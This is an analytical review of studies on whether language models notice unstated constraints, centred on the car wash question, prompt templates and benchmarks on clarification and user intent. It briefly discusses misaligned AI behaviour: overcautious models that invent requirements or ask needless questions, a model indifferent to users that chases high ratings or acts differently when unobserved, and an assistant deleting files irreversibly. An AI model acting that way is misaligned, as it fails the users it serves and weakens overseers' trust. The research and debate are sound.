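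Jo also attributes a further ten percentage points to the facts and another five to the road trip note. These are differences of two replies and one reply. If the additions had no effect, all three errors would still fall in the same group, either with the additions or without them, nearly one time in four.

Across all six prompts, about 70% of the wrong answers gave distance as the only reason, about 20% added other reasons such as fuel and the environment, and the rest mentioned that the car had to be there.

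Jo acknowledges that the follow-up question was leading. It pointed out the conflict between walking and getting the car washed, so the high correction rates show only that the model can correct its answer once someone describes the problem. Jo also found it paradoxical that the template produced the best first answers but the lowest correction rate, and suggests that a structured argument for walking is harder to abandon. That may be right, but only four replies with the template were wrong, and the model corrected two of them. Those four errors may also have been unusually hard to correct, since the template had already prevented the others.

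### What the model wrote as its task

Jo attributes the improvement to the second step of the template. In all 17 right answers, the model described the task in terms of the car, for example as getting the car to the car wash. In all three wrong answers, it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" becomes much more likely.

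If the description of the task had nothing to do with the answer, the three descriptions in terms of the person would match the three wrong answers only once in 1,140 tries. But the categories are less clear than this suggests. Jo's example of a description that leads to walking is "Get yourself and your car to the car wash efficiently", which also says that the car has to get there. Someone who hasn't seen the answers should sort the descriptions again.

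The link also doesn't show that the description affects the answer, because a model that already leans towards driving may be more likely to describe the task in terms of the car. To test this, a researcher could write the task line for the model, using each description half the time, and let the model complete the reply. If Jo is right, the answers should match the researcher's descriptions.

### The same template in a longer prompt

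In March 2026, InterviewMate itself answered "walk". Its system prompt had grown to more than 60 lines and still contained the template. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* compares this long prompt with the ten-line one from the first study, this time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off. The long prompt has the model play a job candidate, so Jo tried it with two candidates' career histories.

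| System prompt | "Drive" answers | Replies that state the need for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lines with the template | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Long prompt, first candidate | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Long prompt, second candidate | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Another 100 runs with the short prompt all produced the right answer, so the true success rate for this question and this model is probably above 96%. But the study didn't include Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to the template. The newer model might have answered "drive" fairly often without it.

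Jo thinks the long prompt makes the model give its conclusion before it reasons. The evidence is one reply from a separate manual test. The reply began "Short answer: Walk." The model then worked through the template, wrote that the car had to go to the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

The 40 runs with the long prompt don't fit this explanation well. If the model usually reasoned correctly after a premature "walk", most of the wrong replies should mention the need for the car. Jo's program, which searches for set phrases, found no mention of it in 33 of the 40 replies. The program may have missed some mentions, but it's more likely that the model rarely worked out that the car was needed.

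The wording of the long prompt also gives only weak support to Jo's explanation. Jo blames two instructions. One, "Point first", isn't in the prompt as the paper prints it. The other, "Lead with specifics, not generalities", asks for concrete details but doesn't clearly ask for the conclusion first. The instruction to use 30 to 60 words for most answers is a more obvious possible cause, because it leaves little room for four steps. The model's role as a job candidate might also matter, because a candidate wants to sound decisive.

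Deleting one instruction at a time would show which one makes the model do worse. Jo proposes trying prompts of intermediate length and moving the template to different positions, which would help separate the effect of length from that of particular instructions.

The follow-up also corrects the first study. Jo now says that InterviewMate's original answer of "drive" probably wasn't due to the template and couldn't be reproduced. Jo also says the first experiment tested a much simpler prompt than the one InterviewMate uses. Jo deserves credit for the correction, since the first study had made the product look good.

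### What the facts about the car mean for the third view

The facts in Jo's first experiment placed the car in the driveway, which should have ruled out the third view's assumption that the speaker doesn't need to bring it. If that assumption had caused all the errors, nearly all of them should have gone away, but the model went only from no right answers to six in 20. That misreading can therefore explain at most about 30% of the wrong answers, or about 54% at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A defender could say that the user might have a second car, but that is far-fetched. A more reasonable objection is that the model paid little attention to facts in the system prompt, but a model that overlooks a stated fact about the car isn't reasoning carefully about the speaker's circumstances.

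Even the six right answers may not be due to the car's location. In the follow-up, replacing one candidate's career history with another's changed the score by the same amount, from none to six out of 20, though a career history contains no information about where a car is. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that the score can change this much without relevant information.

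The template's effect is even harder to explain on the third view. The template gave the model no information about where the car was, yet the model usually recommended driving. If the model had assumed that the car was already at the car wash, asking it to describe the situation should have made it state that assumption, and the answer should have stayed "walk".

It seems that the model hadn't considered the car's location until the template made it write down the task. Another possible explanation is that the template makes the question look like an exercise rather than a sincere request for advice, as the word "brainteaser" might. This seems less likely, because the expert role already included a request for careful thought and had no effect.

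### Three prompts on paired questions

Jo asked only about a car wash, so neither study would detect the opposite mistake, which is assuming the car is needed when it isn't. For example, a model asked about going to a coffee shop might describe its task as "get your car to the coffee shop."

*The Model Says Walk* tested three general prompts on CORE-100's paired scenarios. The first told the model to think step by step, the second to list the conditions that must be true to accomplish the goal, and the third to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. The third is the closest to Jo's template. The table shows how each prompt changed the models' selectivity.

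| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

The researchers had registered these 12 comparisons in advance. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, so they used the Holm correction. It requires the smallest of the 12 *p*-values to be below 0.05/12 = 0.0042, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal had the smallest *p*-value, 0.0032, and met its threshold. GPT-OSS-120B's loss from the same prompt had the next smallest, 0.0102, and did not.

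R1's accuracy when the constraint applied rose only from 96.4% to 99.7%, but it also over-applied constraints slightly less often. With so few errors left, it must have got at least 98% of the presence constraints right, up from 85%. So for one model, a prompt to work out what the goal requires had almost exactly the effect we would expect from Jo's explanation.

GPT-5.4 had much more room to improve, since it missed more than half of the presence constraints. All three prompts raised its accuracy with the constraint by only 0.4 percentage points. It had made no errors on the other kinds of constraint, so if it still made none, its accuracy on presence constraints rose from about 47% to about 50%. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions evidently didn't make it treat the object's location as one of them, or it may have skipped the list because the test asked it to choose between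 two fixed answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 already answered correctly whenever the constraint applied. A prompt could therefore improve its results only by making it less cautious when the constraint was absent, and no prompt clearly did so.

The researchers point out that these results apply to three wordings on four models. They also tried a fourth prompt, which they left out of the main comparison. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still work. With this prompt, R1 gave the cautious answer 31 percentage points more often when the constraint was absent, and no more often when it applied. Its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A prompt can therefore make a model much less selective, and CORE-100 can detect this.

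### Where the earlier gains came from

The first version of *The Model Says Walk* was more optimistic. On the older Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), the prompt to list the necessary conditions raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 9.0 for Llama 4 Scout, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The revised paper splits the results by whether the constraint applies. It counts a question as correct only if all ten answers to it are right:

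| Model | All 500 questions | With the constraint | Without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

Llama 4 Scout got worse at the questions the prompt was supposed to help with, those with a hidden constraint. The number it got right every time fell from 95 to 81 out of 142. On the 141 questions without a hidden constraint, that number rose from 40 to 82. The prompt made the model less cautious in general, which raised its total because it had been much too cautious before.

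GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question, which suggests it got better at telling them apart. But the same prompt lowered its selectivity on CORE-100. That result deserves more weight because CORE-100's pairs are better matched and its scores don't depend on a language model's grading.

The scoring on HOB also magnifies small changes. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time gets all ten answers right 60% of the time. At 98%, it gets all ten right 82% of the time. A prompt that made GPT-5.4 only slightly more consistent could therefore raise its score a lot.

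The first version made another optimistic claim, that a small hint in the question raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. One hint changed "get my car washed" to "get my car washed at the car wash". But the scores with and without a hint probably come from different sets of questions, so the 15 points probably don't measure how much a hint helps on the same question. Every model's score with a hint is a multiple of 1/37, so those scores seem to be based on 37 questions. The scores without a hint are so close to the models' scores on the whole benchmark that they probably cover most of it, including questions with no constraint.

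### The claim that every prompt does harm

Li and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in August 2026. They tried four prompts of the same kinds on ten models and reported that all four made models far more likely to over-apply constraints. On average, accuracy fell by 42 to 48 percentage points when the constraint was absent and rose by only one to four when it was present. The harm appeared in all 40 combinations of model and prompt.

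CORE-100 shows nothing like this. The table gives the increase in over-applied constraints, in percentage points, for the four models that both studies tested:

| Model | Prompt | Li and colleagues | CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Think step by step | 40.4 | 1.3 |
| | List the conditions | 35.1 | −2.7 |
| | Break down the goal | 35.4 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Think step by step | 56.9 | 1.3 |
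| | List the conditions | 53.4 | 3.6 |
| | Break down the goal | 56.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Think step by step | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| | List the conditions | 44.7 | 4.9 |
| | Break down the goal | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Think step by step | 63.7 | −0.5 |
| | List the conditions | 54.4 | −1.3 |
| | Break down the goal | 59.6 | 0.2 |

The scenarios and answer formats differ, and the August paper, though it came out later, uses data from May rather than July. None of this seems enough to explain gaps of 30 to 60 points. R1's result is especially hard to believe. R1 always reasons step by step, so telling it to do so should change very little, yet its accuracy without the constraint supposedly fell from 76% to about 20%.

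Li and colleagues say the harm arises because every prompt makes models mention the hidden constraint, whether or not it applies, and mentioning it leads to the cautious answer. They count a reply as mentioning the constraint if it shares at least two content words with a description of it. If the description is "the car must be at the car wash", the reply "Walk, the car wash is close" would count because it contains "car" and "wash". Longer replies also share more words with any description. The finding that 84% to 96% of the replies mentioned the constraint is therefore weak evidence that the models took it into account.

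### What the grader was shown

A grading error is the obvious possible explanation, because a language model, Qwen3-32B, scored all the replies in the August paper. In the audit of CORE-100, a grader was given instructions that described a constraint even for the versions without one, and it rejected nearly every correct answer to those versions. The same mistake in the August paper would produce a large fall in accuracy on exactly those versions.

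But it isn't clear that this grader had faulty instructions. Li and colleagues say they used the grading prompt from *The Model Says Walk*, where the HOB grader received a note whenever the constraint was absent. They don't say whether their own grader got the same note.

Without any added prompt, the models scored 50% to 87% on the versions without the constraint. If the same grader had been rejecting nearly every correct answer, those scores would have been close to zero, so they are evidence against a fault that affected every run. If faulty instructions caused the fall in scores, they must have affected only the runs with added prompts.

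R1's other results suggest that something did go wrong in the later runs. With the four prompts, it scored between 20% and 25% on these versions. It scored about as low in the same paper's test of thinking budgets, where the researchers had not changed how R1 worked.

Another possible explanation is that the answer key still listed the original scenario's answer. R1's accuracy of 76% would then appear as 24%, which is close to its scores with the prompts. This explanation fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because its 60% would appear as 40%, and it scored 20% to 28% with the prompts. The published details don't show which fault occurred, or rule out that the prompts did some harm. Regrading the stored replies, using a program or people who know which version they are reading, could settle this.

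The scores on versions *with* the constraint are more trustworthy, because the faulty grader in the audit made no mistakes on those. On these versions, the August results agree quite well with the others. Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse with every prompt, as it did on HOB. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Jo's first study, had some of the largest gains, rising from 84% to 94% when told to break down the goal.

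### What a prompt can change

A prompt can fix a model's answer to one known question without making the model better at noticing hidden constraints. Jo's ten-line prompt reliably makes Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommend driving to the car wash, but nobody has shown that the model would still recommend walking if the speaker wanted to buy a gift card there.

A prompt can also make a model more or less cautious in general. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how cautious the model already was and which questions people ask it. Llama 4 Scout became less cautious when it listed conditions, and R1 became more cautious when it imagined that something was missing. In Wu and colleagues' study, the instructions that made models reject more impossible requests may also have worked by making the models more cautious.

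Making a model better at telling when a constraint applies is the most useful change and the hardest to achieve. R1's gain from breaking down the goal is the only clear example of this in the CORE-100 comparisons. A user who knows about the constraint can state it, which brought every model in CORE-100 to at least 95%. A general prompt mainly helps users who haven't thought of the constraint, and they can't tell in advance whether the question has one.

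The best way to test Jo's template would be to run it on CORE-100 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model misses 31% of presence constraints and over-applies constraints of all kinds 23% of the time, so both error rates have room to fall. If the template works by making the model state the goal, both should fall. If it works by making the model favour the cautious option, the model should miss fewer presence constraints but over-apply constraints more often.

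## What these failures imply for inferring what users want

Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to walk to the car wash loses a minute or two. Marina Danilevsky, the researcher who told IBM that constant questions would drive users crazy, wonders what people are trying to achieve with such challenges, since people can also be led to give wrong answers. Danilevsky argues that it isn't surprising when a model misses the point of a deliberately unclear question, and says the car wash question no longer works as a challenge because models have learned the answer.

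That last claim was premature, since most of the models in Opper's later poll still answered "walk". The rest of the sceptical case is reasonable. Few people need advice about a 50-metre trip, and anyone who follows the wrong advice will notice the mistake when they arrive without the car.

A better reason to take the failures seriously is that the same model can be right on one run and wrong on the next. This also happens in longer tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each agent ran three times on 288 instructions with something unclear or left out. Agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once on 39.9% of these and all three times on 11.0%. So they failed at least once on nearly three-quarters of the instructions they could handle. Agents also failed about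 a quarter of the time with complete instructions, so missing information isn't the only cause.

### What users leave out of real requests

People do leave important information out of their requests. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports with citations. They examined 203 questions that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer. In 176, the final wording added information, most often a limit such as a period or place (45%) or a precise technical term (37%). These questions aren't representative of all questions, since people mostly reword a question when the first answer disappoints them.

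The team then removed the same kinds of information from test questions and gave the shortened questions to three research agents. The agents' reports met the original need less well, but their citations supported the claims about as often as before. A reader might not notice that such a well-sourced report answered a broader question than the intended one.

The scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) are closer to the car wash question. Each gives an agent a short request and control of a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent must switch the sound to mono, because each earbud otherwise plays only half of a stereo recording, and centre the left-right balance, which is skewed to one side. Switching to mono pauses the podcast,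 so the agent must also resume it.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 11.2%. These rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one got it fully right. Extended thinking made little difference. With it, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each passed about three more scenarios, while the other models did no better or slightly worse.

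Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 runs in which an agent met some requirements but not others. The agents often acted without checking the calendar or the current settings, although they could have. A model can't make this mistake on the car wash question, because there is nothing to look up.

*UserBench*, by Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), tests whether models can find out preferences that only the user knows. A simulated traveller wants help with parts of a trip, such as flights and hotels, and reveals preferences only as hints, mostly when the model asks. Someone who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule. On average, the 11 models chose an option that met all the preferences for about 22% of the parts of a trip. The database contains about four right options for every 15 wrong or irrelevant ones, so a random pick would do nearly as well. Claude Sonnet 4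 was the best at drawing out preferences, but obtained only 26% of them by asking. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and the traveller was also a language model.

In *AM-Bench*, researchers removed a rule from the instructions, such as a ban on using certain data. Agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but none counted as a success because every finished task broke the missing rule. This is weak evidence that agents are bad at inferring what users want, because a sensible person could not have guessed the rules either. In a scheduling task, for example, the forbidden source was a set of user profiles that the agent had tools to read, and the instructions no longer mentioned the ban. Unlike the need to have the car at the car wash, a company's data policy can't be worked out from a request that omits it.

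### Missing a requirement and inventing one

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant for Friday and invite the whole team. The assistant could miss a requirement by booking a steakhouse when the user's notes say that one colleague is vegetarian. It could also invent a requirement by leaving out a colleague who is on holiday that day, when the user wanted everyone invited.

A small calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Let *p* be the probability that the requirement applies, *M* the cost of missing it and *V* the cost of inventing it. Respecting the requirement costs (1 − *p*)*V* on average and ignoring it costs *pM*, so it is better to respect it when

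*p* > *V* / (*M* + *V*).

If walking to the car wash wastes two minutes when the user needs the car there, and driving wastes one minute when they don't, the assistant should recommend driving whenever the chance that they need the car is above a third.

Suppose a developer trains a model only on requests that contain a hidden requirement. Training never penalizes the model for inventing one, so *V* and the threshold are both zero during training. The model does best by always being cautious, and nothing teaches it when caution is needed. One-sided testing has the same effect more slowly, because a developer who compares several versions will keep the most cautious one.

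*Implicit Intelligence* carries this risk. It penalises some unwanted actions, but every scenario contains an unstated requirement, so an agent gains by assuming there is always one. Even the AirPods scenario could reward an invented requirement. The agent fails unless it centres the audio balance, but the user may have skewed the balance because of poor hearing in one ear. All ten models in CORE-100 over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. We would expect this from one-sided training, but nobody has shown that such training is the cause.

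### When to act, cover both cases or ask

An assistant unsure of what the user wants can act on the more likely reading, cover both readings or ask. The best choice depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong and how much each option could inconvenience or harm the user. The table compares two requests, using invented numbers. In the first, the assistant is 95% sure that the user needs the car at the car wash, and if it is wrong, the user wastes a minute on a needless drive. In the second, the user wants to delete old files, and there is a 5% chance that one of them is the only copy of ten hours' work.

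| Response | Car wash | Deleting files, user present | Deleting files, user away for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likelier reading | 3 seconds | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cover both cases | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Ask first | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 hour |

The first row is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. For the car wash, covering both cases means adding "unless your car is already there", which takes a few seconds to read. For the files, it means deleting those that have a backup and listing the rest. The best choice is different in each column. The assistant should say "drive" for the car wash, ask before deleting files if the user is there to answer, and otherwise delete only what the user could restore.

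A 30-second question is worth asking to avoid a possible ten-hour loss, even if the chance of that loss is only one in 1,200. If the possible loss is one minute, the question is worth asking only if the chance is above one half, but a conditional answer is worth giving at a chance of about one in 12.

*UserBench* shows that covering several cases can work well. When Qian and colleagues let models offer more than one option, GPT-4o included a right one for 72.5% of the parts of a trip, up from 36.1% when limited to one, even though it drew out fewer of the traveller's preferences. The scoring favours long lists because it counts only the best option on each, but a traveller might well prefer choosing from a short list to answering many questions.

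### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when the models were just asked to answer, even the Claude models, which sought clarification most often, did so on only about 5%.

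The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called 70% of questions ambiguous, regardless of whether they were, would appear to recognise 70% of the ambiguous ones. The prompt also included an instruction to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions. A user who asks about *Annie* would probably rather have all three names than a clarifying question.

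Newer models differ widely in how often they ask users for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 office tasks per model, each with something missing from the instructions and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. By then, an agent may have to redo some of its work.

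The model that asks most isn't necessarily the best judge of when to ask. *LHAW* (2026), a related set of tasks, classifies the faults in models' questions. In trials where it asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification 38% of the time, while the Gemini models asked for too little 31% of the time. *CLEAT* (2026) tests this judgment by scoring models on clear instructions as well as vague ones, and finds that methods that ask equally often can differ a lot in how well they judge when a question is needed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that extra questions in software work can waste the user's effort without improving the result.

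Whether agents ask for clarification also depends on what is missing. Huang and colleagues estimate how much agents would gain if users answered their questions. Those estimates imply that agents asked in at least 24% of runs when the goal was missing and in roughly 5% to 10% when a rule was missing. An agent can't start without a goal, but a request that lacks a rule can still look complete. The same is true of a request with a hidden constraint, such as the car wash question, where a model would have to think of the car before it could ask where it is.

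The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, the reports with a stated assumption had lost more quality than those from agents that gave no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice mainly the larger gaps, which would do more damage anyway, so this result doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Readers can at least correct an assumption if the report states it.

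*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and models on a shared task in which some instructions were ambiguous. People rarely asked about the ambiguity and acted on an assumption instead, while the models sometimes asked. Asking few questions is therefore a fault only where a wrong guess would be worse than the interruption.

### What developers ask of their models

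OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version of the Model Spec, a document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The defaults it lists include asking clarifying questions when necessary, which helps a model avoid missing what the user wants, and being as helpful as possible "without overstepping", which discourages it from assuming goals the user doesn't have. OpenAI's later announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that models should work to understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions and uncertain details.

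The October 2025 version gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. This is similar to the reasoning in the table above, where deleting files justifies asking a question but a trip to the car wash doesn't.

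Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. *Claude's new constitution* says the document explains what being helpful means and is the final authority on how Claude should behave, so all other training should be consistent with it.

The closest measurement to the desktop example comes from 56 scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence* about irreversible actions, such as deleting old documents to free up space. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 50.0% of these, GPT-5.2-pro 48.2% and GPT-5.2 39.3%. These rates are well short of what OpenAI describes, but the comparison is harsh because the scenarios are difficult by design and the agents couldn't ask the user questions, as OpenAI recommends. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.2's many questions meet the standard, because "when necessary" and "as appropriate" don't specify how likely or how serious an error has to be.

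### Three failures with different remedies

When an assistant doesn't do what the user wanted, it may have failed to infer the goal, failed to act on it, or been indifferent to it.

| Failure | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't infer the goal | It recommends walking because 50 metres is a short distance | More context, a prompt to work out what the goal requires, training on paired examples |
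| It infers the goal but doesn't act on it | It notes that the car has to go through the wash, then recommends walking | A check of the answer against the goal, training that rewards acting on a problem it has noticed |
| It understands the goal but isn't moved by it | It recommends whatever earns a high rating, even when its reasoning shows that the car will stay dirty | Changing what training rewards, and testing behaviour when nobody seems to be checking |

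A remedy for one of these failures can be useless for another. Telling an indifferent model more about the user's goal wouldn't help, because its problem isn't a lack of understanding. Asking about the relevant fact separately helps to identify the first failure, because a model that can't state the fact can't have used it. Distinguishing the second from the third is harder, since in both cases the model knows the fact but doesn't use it in its answer. One sign of indifference would be errors that consistently serve some other aim, such as a higher rating.

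The car wash errors show no such pattern. They depend on the distance, the wording and chance, and mostly disappear when the prompt states the constraint. A model indifferent to the user's goal would be less likely to change its answer, though it might if training had rewarded it for following explicit statements. The first two failures both occur, in the car wash answers and in Wu and colleagues' study of impossible requests.

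### Does understanding people make AI easier to align?

The difference between understanding a goal and being motivated by it is central to a dispute about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that language models have made part of that problem easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected.

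Those researchers had stressed how hard it is to specify a goal completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky described someone who wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie that grants the wish by throwing her out of it. Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. In both stories, the instruction leaves out most of what the person cares about.

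Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally does what people mean rather than what they literally say, and that it can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Developers could therefore use such a model's judgements of outcomes in place of a specification that nobody knows how to write. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AI never to understand them. A year later, Barnett restated the point more simply, saying that people around 2015 worried about systems that would rigidly follow a flawed goal, and that today's models usually don't behave like that.

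Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what the system prefers, which giving it a good model of human values doesn't do. Another commenter on Barnett's post objected that a program could just as well phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Others answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's judgement could be built into the system that makes the decisions.

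Vojta Kovarik takes a position between the two, accepting that current models do care about our preferences. Kovarik thinks the real question is whether much more powerful models will do so robustly, including in unfamiliar situations and under strong pressure to optimise. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related point that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could be acting that way for many different reasons.

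The answer "walk" differs from the genie's mistake, although both answer the question asked and defeat its purpose. The broom floods the room by pursuing its instruction too far, while the model gives the usual advice about short trips and usually corrects itself when reminded of the car. The errors do not refute Barnett either, because Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, and many people in the Rapidata survey made the same mistake.

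These errors matter for the proposal to use a model as a judge, because a search for plans that the judge approves will also find bad plans that it approves by mistake. Suppose a planning system proposes 100 plans that each violate some unstated requirement, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one, independently of the others. The chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A judge that is right 99% of the time would therefore be a poor safeguard against a system that keeps proposing plans until one passes, even though it would give excellent advice on errands.

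Missing an unstated goal is a problem of competence and reliability, and better training may well reduce it. We can't infer what a model is trying to achieve from its answer to the car wash question, because a model that cared about its users and one that only wanted a good rating would both have reason to say "drive". Yudkowsky's objection would still stand even if a model never missed a hidden constraint.
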